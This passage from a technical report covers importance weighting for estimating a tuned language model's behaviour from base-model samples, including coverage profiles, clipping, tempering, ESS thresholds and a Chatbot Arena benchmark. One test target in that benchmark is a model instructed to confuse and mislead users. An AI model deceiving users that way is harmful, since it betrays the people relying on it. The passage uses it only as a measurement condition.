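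With 10 nats, the fitted k should be between 1.5 and 2. Taken literally, this would mean the weights have no finite mean, which is impossible for correct weights. Their true tail index is zero, because the log-weights are normal and so every power of w has a finite average. The fit describes only the part of the tail that 1,000 samples reach, where the largest weights grow so fast that the estimate can't be trusted. The diagnostic therefore gives the right warning, even though k is wrong for the whole distribution. But it gives no warning of the new behaviour, because a curve fitted to the sampled weights can't show a separate group of responses beyond them.

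Of the base-only checks in the table, only the average weight detects the new behaviour. Its value of 0.5 means that the kinds of responses in the sample account for half of the tuned model's probability. The self-normalised estimate discards this information, which is another reason to report both.

This check requires exact weights, because the temperature and software errors described earlier can also move the average away from 1. It also can't detect small omissions. If the new behaviour made up 1% of the tuned model's responses, the expected average weight without it would be 0.99. With 1,000 responses and weights with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than the 0.01 difference. An average close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a sample contains every behaviour of interest.

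### Coverage profiles

In both cases, a few responses from the tuned model show whether the base sample is large enough. In the new-behaviour case, there is a 99.9% probability that at least one of ten tuned responses would include the behaviour, and the evaluator would see from its weight of 50,000 that 1,000 base samples are far too few. The evaluator only needs the responses' log-probabilities under both models, not grades.

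Theorists of language model training have a name for what such a sample measures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile, which for a base and a tuned model is

Cov(N) = P1(w ≥ N)

The coverage profile, Cov(N), is the share of tuned responses that are at least N times less likely under the base model than under the tuned model. Lower values mean better coverage. Unlike KL, the profile describes the whole distribution of log-weights. In the new-behaviour case, Cov(N) is 50% for every N from 1 to 50,000 and zero above that. With a KL of 10 nats and normally distributed log-weights, it falls gradually, from 75% at N = 1,000 to 50% at 22,000 and 20% at a million.

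In terms of this profile, the condition from Beh and colleagues is that reweighting works when Cov(εn) is close to zero even for small ε. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov(N) is at most KL/log(N/e), but this bound is loose. For a KL of 10 nats and a million samples, the bound is 78%, while the actual value is 20%.

To study how well a trained model can find good answers through repeated sampling, Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and measured the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeded. For large N, the coverage profile predicted this chance better than KL did. KL kept improving during training even when coverage got worse. KL at the end of training also grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage didn't depend on length. A large KL divergence on long responses therefore doesn't prove that coverage is poor. However, these results concern a model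 trained to imitate the target distribution, and a base model was not trained to imitate its tuned version.

*TailSFT* (2026) uses the success rate over many attempts as a substitute for the coverage profile, which usually can't be measured in its setting because nobody knows the probabilities of the training text. An evaluator who can score responses with both models doesn't have this problem.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a related measure called response coverage in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. It is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so a few hard prompts can dominate it. They prove that a basic reinforcement learning method can make optimal responses exponentially rare partway through training, even as the average reward rises, before the model recovers. In their constructed example, the base model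 needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. An evaluator choosing among stored samples shouldn't assume that a later checkpoint always covers the final model better than the base model does.

The proof of the Chatterjee–Diaconis upper bound also gives a practical way to use the profile. For a score between 0 and 1 and any cap a, the same steps show that

average absolute error ≤ √(a/n) + 2 Cov(a)

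Suppose an evaluator draws 300 tuned responses and none has a weight of 1,000 or more. Then, with 95% confidence, Cov(1,000) is at most 1%. The error bound is 0.12 with 100,000 base samples and 0.05 with a million. These bounds are tight enough for estimating a common behaviour but not one that occurs in 1% of responses, because that behaviour could be absent from all 300 tuned responses.

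## What self-normalisation, clipping and tempering do to the estimate

An evaluator who can't collect enough responses from the base model can alter the weights instead. Self-normalisation divides the weights by their sum, clipping caps them, and tempering raises them to a power below 1. All three can reduce the variance of the estimate, and clipping and tempering also raise the effective sample size (ESS).

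Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, show what altered weights estimate. Suppose a rule φ replaces each weight w with φ(w). With enough base responses, the self-normalised estimate approaches the average score under the distribution

Q(y) = π0(y) × φ(w(y)) / E0[φ(w)]

Q is the tuned model unless φ changes the relative sizes of the weights. The ESS of the altered weights has population value n / (1 + χ²(Q ‖ π0)), so it measures how close Q, rather than the tuned model, is to the base model. A rule that raises the ESS therefore moves Q closer to the base model, which may or may not improve the estimate for the tuned model.

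### The bias of self-normalisation

Let A be the sample average of w × f and B the average weight, so that the self-normalised estimate is A/B. Their expected values are μ, the tuned model's true average score, and 1. The error of the estimate is exactly (A − μB)/B. When B is close to 1, we can replace 1/B with 1 − (B − 1), which gives

A/B − μ ≈ (A − μB) − (A − μB)(B − 1)

The first term averages zero. The second is a product of two averages over the same n responses, so its expected value is the covariance for a single response divided by n. Therefore

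bias ≈ E0[w² (μ − f)] / n = −Cov1(w, f) / n

where Cov1 is the covariance over the tuned model's responses. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025) derives the same formula by the delta method, and *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) proves, under some extra conditions, that the bias is exactly of order 1/n.

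The estimate is too low when the tuned model's high-scoring responses also have high weights, as they usually do after tuning for reward. In the toy case with three possible responses, the formula gives a bias of −0.28 for the frequency of C with 50 base responses. Averaging over all possible samples gives an expected estimate of 0.31, compared with a true frequency of 0.60. With 1,000 base responses, the bias is only −0.014.

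For large samples, *Large Language Bayes* (2025) bounds the variance by δ² (1 + χ²)/n, where δ is the largest possible distance between a score and μ. This bound equals δ² divided by the population ESS, and the same reasoning bounds the bias by δ divided by the population ESS. If the population ESS is 100, the standard error is therefore at most 0.1δ and the bias at most 0.01δ. For a behaviour that appears in half of the tuned responses, δ is 0.5, so the standard error is at most 0.05, which is the standard error 100 fresh samples would give. If the behaviour appears in only 1% of them, δ is 0.99 and the upper limit is about ten times the standard error of 100 fresh samples.

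These approximations fail when the population ESS is near 1, but the self-normalised estimate still lies between the lowest and highest sampled scores, because the normalised weights are never negative and add up to 1. It therefore can't produce an impossible frequency like the 1.20 that the ordinary estimate gave for C. If one response holds 99% of the weight and scores range from 0 to 1, the estimate is within 0.01 of that response's score.

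With a single base response, the estimate is that response's score, so on average it equals the base model's mean. Small samples therefore pull the estimate towards that mean. For C, the expected estimate is 0.01 with one response and 0.31 with 50, and it approaches 0.60 as the sample grows.

### Normalising within a prompt or across prompts

An evaluator with many prompts can divide each weight by the total weight for its own prompt or for all prompts. Correct weights average 1 for every prompt, so both methods converge to the right answer, but they need different kinds of data to do so.

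Normalising the weights within each prompt gives every prompt its proper share of the result. The bias then depends on the number of responses per prompt, and adding more prompts doesn't reduce it. With one response per prompt, which is common in usage logs, each weight is divided by itself, so the estimate is the unweighted average over the base-model samples.

Normalising across prompts makes the bias shrink as the total number of responses grows. But a prompt whose sample happens to include a response with a large weight then has too much influence on the estimate.

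Altered weights create a further problem because their average differs between prompts. Suppose tuning left the model's behaviour unchanged on half of the prompts and changed it as in the toy case on the other half. With a cap of 10, the average weight is 1 for the unaffected prompts and 0.5 for the affected ones. Normalising across prompts would give the affected prompts a third of the total weight instead of half, however many responses the evaluator draws.

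### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c with c. The bias of the ordinary estimate is then the excess weight times the score:

bias = −E0[(w − c)+ × f]

Here (w − c)+ is the amount by which w exceeds the cap, or zero if it doesn't. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) derives this formula and a limit on the variance:

variance ≤ (c/n) × E1[f²]

The limit holds because the square of a clipped weight is at most c × w. For scores between 0 and 1, an estimate from 100c responses therefore has a standard error of at most 0.1, even if the unclipped weights have infinite variance. But the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows unless the cap rises too.

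Setting f to 1 everywhere shows that E0[(w − c)+] is the share of the tuned model's probability that the cap cuts away. What remains is proportional to the smaller of π1(y) and c × π0(y), and self-normalisation scales it back up to a total of 1. The bias becomes

bias = E0[(w − c)+ × (μ − f)] / (1 − share cut away)

so clipping does no harm if the part cut away has the same average score as the whole.

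In best-of-16 sampling, the weight is 16u^15, where u is the reward quantile, the share of base responses that score lower. The tuned model's average quantile is 16/17, or 0.941, and the base model's is 0.5. The table shows large-sample values for different caps.

| Cap | Tuned probability cut away | ESS/n | Self-normalised mean quantile | Ordinary mean quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.1% | 0.941 | 0.941 |
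| 8 | 16% | 14.5% | 0.933 | 0.782 |
| 4 | 42% | 17.9% | 0.918 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 63% | 21.5% | 0.901 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 78% | 24.9% | 0.884 | 0.195 |
| Below every weight | Nearly 100% | 100% | 0.500 | Nearly 0 |

Clipping the weights at 4 raises the ESS by almost half but makes the self-normalised estimate worse. With 1,000 base responses, the standard error without clipping is 0.0037. Clipping lowers it to 0.0034 but adds a bias of 0.024, so the total error is more than six times as large. The unclipped estimate is precise because the responses with large weights all have quantiles close to 1.

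Once the cap is below every sampled weight, all the clipped weights are equal, so the ESS is n and the self-normalised estimate is the unweighted average over the base-model samples. Without normalisation, the estimate instead falls to zero as the cap does. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes this as the extreme end of the trade-off between bias and variance.

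Some systems use masking, which drops responses whose weights exceed the cap instead of clipping those weights. With a cap of 4, masking best-of-16 removes 77% of the tuned model's probability and gives a mean quantile of 0.858. It also lowers ESS/n to 11.0%, below its value with unmodified weights.

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, lets the cap grow with the sample. The rule, as Vehtari and colleagues state it, is

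c = √n × average weight

With this cap, c/n tends to zero as n grows, so the variance disappears, and the cap rises without limit, so the bias disappears too. For 1,000 responses the cap is about 32, which would not clip any best-of-16 weights. But if the KL divergence is 10 nats and the log-weights are normal, the rule removes 89% of the tuned model's probability with 1,000 responses, 68% with a million and 29% with ten billion. Vehtari and colleagues object that the rule biases the largest weights downwards, and they replace those weights with values from a distribution fitted to the tail.

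Clipping can also provide a range for the true value. If the score is between 0 and 1, the probability cut away adds between zero and its full amount to the average. The true average therefore lies between the expected value of the ordinary clipped estimate and that value plus the share cut away. An evaluator can estimate this share as 1 minus the average clipped weight, and the variance limit applies to both quantities. For best-of-16 with a cap of 4, the range is 0.53 to 0.95. If tuning raised a behaviour from one in 100,000 responses to one in two, a sample of 1,000 would probably miss it, but the range for its frequency would be 0 to 0.50, before allowing for sampling error. This method needs exact weights, because self-normalised weights always average 1 and so can't be used to estimate the missing share.

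### Tempering

Tempering raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. The distribution it estimates follows directly from the definition of the weight:

π0(y) × [π1(y)/π0(y)]^α = π1(y)^α × π0(y)^(1−α)

Multiplying the base model's probabilities by w^α and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a model between the base and tuned models. Up to a constant, w^α is the exact importance weight for this model, which is the base model when α is 0 and the tuned model when α is 1.

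For a KL-penalised optimum, the in-between model has weights proportional to exp(αr/β), so it is the model that the same training would have produced with the larger penalty β/α. If rewards are normal and tuning raised the average reward by two standard deviations, ESS/n is 1.8%. Setting α to one half raises ESS/n to 37% but reduces the estimated gain to one standard deviation.

For best-of-16, tempering with α = 0.64 gives the same ESS/n as clipping at a cap of 4. The tempered estimate of the mean quantile is 0.914, slightly further from the true value than the clipped estimate of 0.918. For a pass/fail filter, neither tempering nor clipping changes the self-normalised estimate, because every passing response has the same weight.

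In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) choose α automatically during reinforcement learning. They prove that the ESS never rises as α increases, so a simple search can find the largest α that meets a chosen ESS target. TETPO draws eight responses per prompt and requires an ESS of at least 6.8 (85% of eight). Prompts that already meet this target keep their original weights. TETPO normalises the weights within each prompt because the average tempered weight differs between prompts.

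TETPO was tested on mathematics problems with responses from copies of the model that were 1 to 32 updates old. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three training runs. M2PO and GEPO are other methods for stabilising the weights, and GRPO is a standard training method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Model | GRPO | GEPO | M2PO | TETPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
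| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 34.2% | 36.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

This is good evidence that tempering helps training on old responses, but not that tempered weights measure a model accurately. For rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues bound the difference between the in-between model's average reward and the tuned model's by √χ², where χ² is the divergence of the in-between model from the tuned one. With normal log-weights, a KL divergence of 10 nats and an α of 0.3, the bound is about 134, which is uninformative because the difference can't exceed 2. They also note that their sampler truncated the token probabilities but that they used the untruncated values, so the weights in the experiments were approximate.

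An ESS target would cause two more problems for an evaluator. The reported ESS would always be at or above the target, so it would no longer show how far apart the models are. The estimate would also be closest to the base model on the prompts that tuning changed most, because α is lower where the weights are more uneven.

### Altering the ratios of individual tokens

Many training systems use token-level weights, which are the ratios of the tuned model's probability for a token to the base model's. Multiplying the score by the ratio at one position t and averaging over base responses gives the average score when the tuned model chooses token t and the base model writes every other token. This is because the ratio replaces the base model's probability for token t with the tuned model's and leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

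This can be very far from the tuned model's average score. Suppose that tuning raises the probability of a certain token from 0.2 to 0.8 at each of ten positions, and that a response scores 1 only if it has that token at all ten. The tuned model succeeds in 11% of responses, and the base model in about 1 in 10 million. Correcting a single token gives a success rate of about 4 in 10 million.

*Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* points out another error in training, which comes from estimating the value of choosing a token as if the old model will write the rest of the response. Shen and colleagues add that when tokens in the same response have different weights, no single distribution over responses matches them.

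GSPO, another training method, averages over the length of the response, so its ratio is w^(1/T) for a response of T tokens. This is tempering with α equal to 1/T. For 500 tokens, α is 0.002, and even a weight of 22,000 becomes 1.02. Using this ratio as a weight in evaluation would give almost exactly the base average.

Researchers disagree about whether length averaging removes a bias or creates one. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, which describes options in a reinforcement learning software library, Li (2025) points out that ratios of 1.1 per token multiply to 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. A fixed limit on the product therefore rejects long responses even if each token changed no more than in short ones, whereas averaging gives both responses a ratio of 1.1. Shen and colleagues argue that the two responses should have different weights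 because their true importance weights differ. When they added length averaging to their method, training collapsed at around step 350. The positions are partly compatible, since Li uses the averaged ratio only to decide which responses to discard, not to weight them. For measurement, Shen and colleagues are right that the product is the correct weight.

PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO also uses, limits how far each update moves the model. A token stops contributing to the update if its response scored above average and its ratio exceeds an upper limit, often 1.2, or if its response scored below average and its ratio is below a lower limit, often 0.8. Because the rule depends on the score as well as the weight, it would distort any average of those scores.

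M2PO removes the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until the average squared log-ratio falls below a threshold. These are the tokens on which the two models differ most, so they contain the most information about what tuning changed. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found that when responses of different ages were mixed, the rule could discard a large fraction of the eligible tokens, and M2PO's accuracy peaked early and then fell.

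VESPO, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, works on whole responses and uses a smooth curve:

φ(w) = w^a × exp(b(1 − w))

VESPO's weight function comes from looking for a distribution Q that stays near the base model, shifts towards the tuned one and keeps the average weight under Q below a limit. For responses that score above average, a is 2 and b is 3. An unchanged response then has a weight of 1, while a response that the tuned model makes ten times as likely has a weight of about 2 in 10 billion. This would be a very poor estimate of the tuned model's behaviour, because it gives almost no weight to the responses whose probability the tuned model raises most, but it worked well as a training rule. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, VESPO averaged 70.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for GSPO, in runs that split each batch of responses into eight successive updates. With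 64 updates per batch, VESPO still reached 61.8%, while GSPO fell to 47.6%.

### Why training can tolerate a biased target

A training update only has to move the model in a useful direction. Ignoring the most extreme responses makes updates smaller or slightly misdirected, but later updates use newer responses and can correct the error. Large random errors can do more damage than a modest bias, as the collapses on old responses showed. Developers can also judge the result without using the altered weights. For example, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues measured final accuracy with 16 new responses per problem from the trained model.

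In an evaluation, the estimate is the final result, so no later sample corrects it, and a bias towards the base model hides the change that the evaluator wants to measure. Some descriptions of training methods are therefore misleading when applied to evaluation. For example, Li's summary table lists clipped whole-response weights as unbiased, which is true only if no weight exceeds the cap. Typical caps in the library are between 2 and 10.

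### Rejecting estimates with a low ESS

An evaluator can also leave the estimate out when the ESS is too low. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this when it measures how difficult each training problem currently is for a model, defined as the share of the model's attempts that fail. Testing every problem with new attempts would take a lot of compute, so DARE reweights stored attempts from earlier versions of the model. It limits each log-weight to between −4 and 4, which keeps the weights between 1/55 and 55, and then self-normalises the weights within each problem.

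With eight stored attempts, DARE uses the reweighted estimate only if the ESS is at least 3. Otherwise it predicts the difficulty from similar problems. Zhou and colleagues tested five thresholds on 200 held-out problems.

| Minimum ESS | Problems with an accepted estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.219 |
| 2 | 95.0% | 0.201 |
| 3 | 88.7% | 0.189 |
| 4 | 76.4% | 0.219 |
| 5 | 46.2% | 0.250 |

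For comparison, the average error was 0.299 with unweighted old attempts, 0.278 with a predictor based on similar problems, and 0.169 with eight new attempts from the current model. Reweighting recovered most of the benefit of new attempts. This is the clearest case here of altered weights giving a useful measurement, although the two models were versions from the same training run and the system only needed a rough ranking of problems.

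The best threshold also depends on the predictor used for problems that fall below it. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 increased the error because many problems moved from a fairly good reweighted estimate to a worse predictor. A better predictor would justify a stricter threshold, and an evaluator with no other predictor has no reason to copy the value of 3. The theory doesn't provide a threshold either. Zhou and colleagues prove an error bound for clipped, self-normalised estimates, but with their cap, an evaluator would need about 650,000 attempts per problem for the bound's sampling term to give useful precision. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and they rely on the ESS in practice.

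The sample in the previous section that missed a new behaviour already had the maximum computed ESS, so no ESS threshold would reject it.

### Why altered weights add no information about missing responses

The general limit on these repairs follows from three premises:

1. Any estimate based on altered weights depends only on the sampled responses, their scores and their probabilities under the two models.
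2. If the sample contains no response of a certain kind, changing the scores of that kind of response leaves the estimate and its ESS unchanged.
3. Changing those scores can still change the tuned model's true average. If they all go from 0 to 1, the average rises by the tuned model's probability of producing that kind of response.

So when the sample misses a kind of response, the estimate can be the same for two different true values, and it must be wrong by at least half their difference in one of the two cases. For example, the new behaviour makes up half of the tuned model's responses but is almost always missing from 1,000 base responses. If an evaluator wants to know how often the tuned model causes harm, and doesn't know whether the new behaviour is harmful, the two possible harm rates differ by 0.5. When the behaviour is missing from the sample, the estimate is off by at least 0.25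 in one of the two cases however the weights are altered, even if the reported ESS is 1,000.

The argument applies to kinds of response, not individual texts. Two long responses are almost never identical, so even a fresh sample omits nearly every possible text. But even a few fresh responses would probably include the new behaviour.

Information from outside the weights can overcome the limit. For instance, DARE's predictor uses results from other problems, and an evaluator might have a grader that can judge the new behaviour from its description. The estimate is then only as good as that extra source. The next section describes a benchmark of logged responses on which some combinations of weights and graders still fail.

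Altering the weights can still be worthwhile, because a biased estimate can have a smaller total error. Ionides argues this for truncation, which can lower the mean squared error and makes the result less sensitive to the choice of sampling distribution. In the toy case with 50 base responses, the ordinary estimate of C's frequency has a root-mean-square error of 0.84. Self-normalisation reduces this to 0.48, and capping the weights at 20 without normalising reduces it to 0.49.

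Most of that improvement comes from making the estimates smaller. With a cap of 20, the estimate is still zero in three samples out of five, and it is 0.40 when C appears once. Always answering zero, without drawing any responses, would give an error of 0.60, also lower than the ordinary estimate's. The best cap depends on the true frequency of C, and 50 base responses are too few to estimate that frequency.

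## Estimating a tuned model's average quality from logged responses

Off-policy evaluation typically uses one model's logged ratings to estimate the average rating another model would earn on the same prompts. An average over ordinary behaviour is about the easiest thing to estimate from reweighted data, because no single rare response matters much. Landesberg and Narayan tested this use in detail. They expected reweighting to work once they had made the weights more even, but it didn't.

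### The Chatbot Arena test

Landesberg and Narayan selected 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous language models, and had five model configurations answer each one. They dropped 39 prompts with missing or invalid log-probabilities, leaving 4,961. The base model was Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The four targets were an identical copy of the base model, the same model with an elaborate new system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the base model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

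GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and these ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, replaced human grades. The judge, a much smaller model called GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every response at about a sixteenth of the price. The study compared 13 estimators, running each 1,250 times with 500 to 5,000 prompts and GPT-5 ratings for 5% to 100% of them.

The five configurations form ten pairs, and ranking accuracy is the share of those pairs that an estimator orders correctly. The typical error is a root-mean-square error that excludes the misleading model.

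| Estimator | Responses used | Pairs ranked correctly | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | Logged | 38% | 0.160 |
| Stabilised weights | Logged | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Logged and fresh | 78% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Logged and fresh | 91% | 0.022 |
| Uncalibrated judge | Fresh | 91% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated judge | Fresh | 92% | 0.022 |
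| Calibrated judge, adjusted for length | Fresh | 94% | 0.026 |

Neither method that used only logged responses ranked the pairs better than guessing, which would get half of them right. The misleading model should be the easiest to rank, and it appears in four of the ten pairs. But a weighted average of logged ratings can only combine ratings of the base model's responses, and a model told to be helpful seldom writes deliberately misleading answers.

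The 94% comes from new responses, so the table compares reusing old responses with generating new ones and grading them cheaply. This comparison is fair when grading is the main cost.

### How stabilising changes the weights

Stabilising rests on an assumption about the judge. Suppose the expected rating of a response depends only on its judge score s, and call that expected rating R(s). Let m(s) be the average weight of base responses with score s. Then

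E0[w × rating] = E0[w × R(s)] = E0[m(s) × R(s)]

We can therefore replace each weight with m(s), the average weight of responses that have the same judge score s. This reduces the variance without changing the answer. m(s) is also how many times as often the target's responses receive score s as the base model's do.

To estimate m(s), Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down by averaging neighbouring values wherever they are out of order. They fit one rising and one falling curve of weight against judge score on four fifths of the data, and apply both to the remaining fifth. They then mix the two curves with a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that minimise the variance of the weighted scores. If the variance of the resulting weights is above 1, they shrink all the weights towards 1 until the variance equals 1.

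| Target | Raw ESS/n | Stabilised ESS/n |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Misleading model | 0.4% | 84.6% |

The raw ESS figures for the last three targets amount to 20 to 35 responses out of 4,961, and may be too high. According to a caption in the same paper, stabilising raised the ESS more than 3,000-fold for the new system prompt, but the table's figures imply about 160-fold. If the caption is right, the raw ESS for that prompt was below two responses.

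The stabilised figures are high largely because the method caps the variance of the weights. Weights with a mean of 1 and a variance of at most 1 have an ESS of at least half of n, whatever the data. Weights stabilised with this cap therefore always pass the 30% minimum that Landesberg and Narayan recommend.

A high ESS also limits how far the estimate can be from the base model's average. For weights that average 1, the weighted and plain averages differ by at most the standard deviation of the weights times the standard deviation of the scores. At an ESS of 95.4%, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22. The estimate for the new system prompt therefore had to be within 0.22 standard deviations of the scores from the base model's average, however good or bad the new prompt was.

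This probably explains why stabilised weights had a typical error almost as small as the calibrated judge's but ranked models no better than chance. The base model's average is a decent guess for other models of similar quality, but it is useless for telling them apart. Averaging the weights by judge score could help only if the raw weights contained a good estimate of m(s), and they didn't, because so few effective responses were spread over all the scores. Altering weights adds no information about responses the sample lacks, as discussed in the previous section.

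The weights that correspond to the targets had an effective sample size (ESS) below 1%, which correctly indicated that importance weighting would be unreliable. The paper's summary describes the method as failing "despite 90%+ effective sample size", but that figure is the ESS of the altered weights.

### The coverage measure

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage. To measure coverage, they score each response by its average surprisal per token under the target. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so predictable responses score low. They find the cutoff below which 90% of the target's own responses fall, and define coverage as the share of logged responses below that cutoff. Coverage was 49% for the new system prompt, 26% for the misleading model and 19% for the larger model. They advise against using weights when coverage is under 70%.

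The measure feeds into a lower bound on the standard error of the ordinary weighted estimate. Let T be any set of responses, with probability α under the target and β under the base model. Then

standard error ≥ (σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²)

Here σ² is the smallest variance that the rating of any fixed response in T can have, and σ/√n is the noise that would remain even if all weights were equal. The term α/√β grows when the base model rarely produces responses in T. The χ² in the last term is the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions within T, so that term grows when the base model produces responses in T but in different proportions from the tuned model.

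The bound holds because the variance of w × rating is at least the average, over responses, of w² times the variance of the rating for a fixed response. Restricting that average to responses in T gives at least σ² times T's contribution to the average of w², and that contribution equals (α²/β)(1 + χ²).

If T contains every response, α and β are both 1 and the bound becomes σ divided by the square root of the population ESS. The bound is therefore the familiar formula applied to part of the data. It also has two gaps. When a grader always gives the same response the same rating, as a unit test does for a program, σ and the bound are both zero. The proof also uses the true weights, so it doesn't apply to stabilised ones, which introduce bias that the bound doesn't measure. For example, giving every response a weight of 1 would produce a small standard error at any level of coverage, but the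 estimate would be wrong.

The reported numbers don't suggest that coverage is the main difficulty either. Landesberg and Narayan give the factor by which limited coverage inflates the standard error for each target. The paper doesn't explicitly say that this factor is the product of the last two terms of the bound, but if it is, we can divide out the coverage term.

| Target | Coverage | Coverage term | Reported factor | Remaining factor |
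|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 80% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| New system prompt | 49% | 1.3 | 61 | 47 |
| Misleading model | 26% | 1.8 | 38 | 21 |
| Larger model | 19% | 2.1 | 24 | 12 |

Coverage contributes at most a factor of about 2, and uneven weights among the well-covered responses contribute the rest. The best-covered of the three real targets even has the largest factor.

Coverage can be high even when the weights are unusable. Suppose each response has 100 tokens, and at each token the base model chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while the target uses 0.6 and 0.4. Base responses consist mostly of the option both models prefer, so nearly all of them fall below the cutoff and coverage is close to 100%. But each token doubles the mean squared weight, so ESS/n is 2^−100. Landesberg and Narayan argue that coverage must fall exponentially with length whenever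 the models differ at each token, but this example is an exception. The 70% threshold did separate the copy from the other three targets in their benchmark, but four cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Errors in the probabilities

The identical copy has the same parameters and instructions as the base model, so every weight should be 1 and ESS/n should be 100%, but ESS/n was 26%. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 1.2 nats per response, from the relation ESS/n = exp(−V), and a typical weight would be wrong by a factor of three.

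The copy's coverage is also wrong. Its responses come from the same distribution as the base model's, so 90% of the logged responses should have fallen below the cutoff. Only 79.6% did, and the sampling error with nearly 5,000 responses is under one percentage point. Whatever distorted the weights seems to have distorted the coverage figures too.

Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the causes were mismatches in how the text was split into tokens, small variations between identical requests, and rounding. They obtained the probabilities from Fireworks AI, the only hosting company they found that could reliably score supplied chat responses. They recommend checking that repeated requests return identical values, and that the log-probability of the prompt and response together equals the log-probability of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt. They also recommend that the service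 report fixed versions of the model, the tokeniser and the chat template (the formatting placed around each message). Repeating their control with an identical model is the most direct check, and it needs no grades.

Even that control misses any error that both scores share. The models all sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Landesberg and Narayan treat the scored probabilities as exactly those used in sampling because no top-k or top-p limit applied, but this holds only if the scoring also used a temperature of 0.7. If it didn't, the error would cancel in the copy's weights but make the weights for every other target wrong.

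So both problems were present, but Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they "cannot cleanly separate" the effects of the two. They reason that if bad probabilities were the only problem, stabilising should have improved the ranking more than it did. This argument is weak because stabilising smooths faulty weights without correcting them. They also argue that if distance between the models were the only problem, the copy would have had an ESS near 100%. This is sound, but it shows only that errors existed.

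A rough calculation suggests that the errors only partly explain the low ESS of the other three targets. Errors independent of the true weights divide the population ESS by a constant, which is about 3.8 for the copy. Removing errors of that size would raise the other targets' ESS from 0.4–0.7% to only about 1.5–2.7%. But the errors may have been larger for those targets, since some errors probably cancelled for the copy.

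A simulation in the paper, using exact weights and made-up sequences from a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, supports the same conclusion. When the two models differed moderately or strongly, the error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to 0.5 as the sequences lengthened to 400 tokens. Evaluation with fresh sequences kept the error at about 0.01. Distance between the models can therefore ruin the estimate even when the probabilities are exact, as the formulas for response length predict. To learn how much this distance mattered in the Chatbot Arena test, someone would have to run the Llama models on their own hardware until the copy reached 100%, then repeat the comparison.

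Two of the targets were the base model with new instructions, and the third was a separately trained model almost six times as large, so none was a fine-tuned version of the base model. Light tuning could leave a model much closer to its base than any of these targets, so we can infer little about that case from the ESS figures. The probability errors would matter more there because they would account for a larger share of the loss in ESS. With errors like the copy's, a tuned model whose true ESS/n was 50% would appear to have 13%.

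### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate combines weights with a model g that predicts the rating of a response:

estimate = average of g over fresh responses + average of w × (rating − g) over logged responses

The first part is an estimate from predictions alone. The second uses the logged ratings to correct the predictor's errors. The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the weights or the predictions are right.

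In the Chatbot Arena test, the correction did not improve accuracy. With the length adjustment, the doubly robust method ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for the calibrated judge alone. With raw weights, the correction lowered accuracy to 78%. Landesberg and Narayan conclude that the logged data contribute noise when coverage is poor.

Their implementation would probably have gained little even with perfect weights. The correction term used ratings predicted from the judge score instead of the actual GPT-5 ratings. The predictor g was the same kind of curve, fitted without one fifth of the data, so the correction was a weighted average of the difference between two nearly identical curves. The result shows that bad weights can damage a good predictor, but it is a poor test of whether logged human ratings could repair a bad predictor.

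Xiang and colleagues prove that such a repair fails when the models are far apart. If a predictor is always too low, by an amount between two positive limits, the correction is at most the upper limit times the average weight, which is usually close to zero in small samples. In the earlier example with a KL divergence of 10 nats, if the predictor were too low by 0.2 everywhere, the correction would add less than 0.03 in half of all samples of 1,000. In a few other samples it would add far too much, so the variance is also high. Dividing the weights by their sum would fix an error that is the same for every response, but not one that varies between kinds of response.

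### Matching responses by meaning

Two models may almost never produce the same text and still give responses that are similar in meaning. Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, relies on this similarity. It needs human-rated responses from the old model, unrated responses from the new one, and automatic judges that score both sets, but it doesn't need any probabilities.

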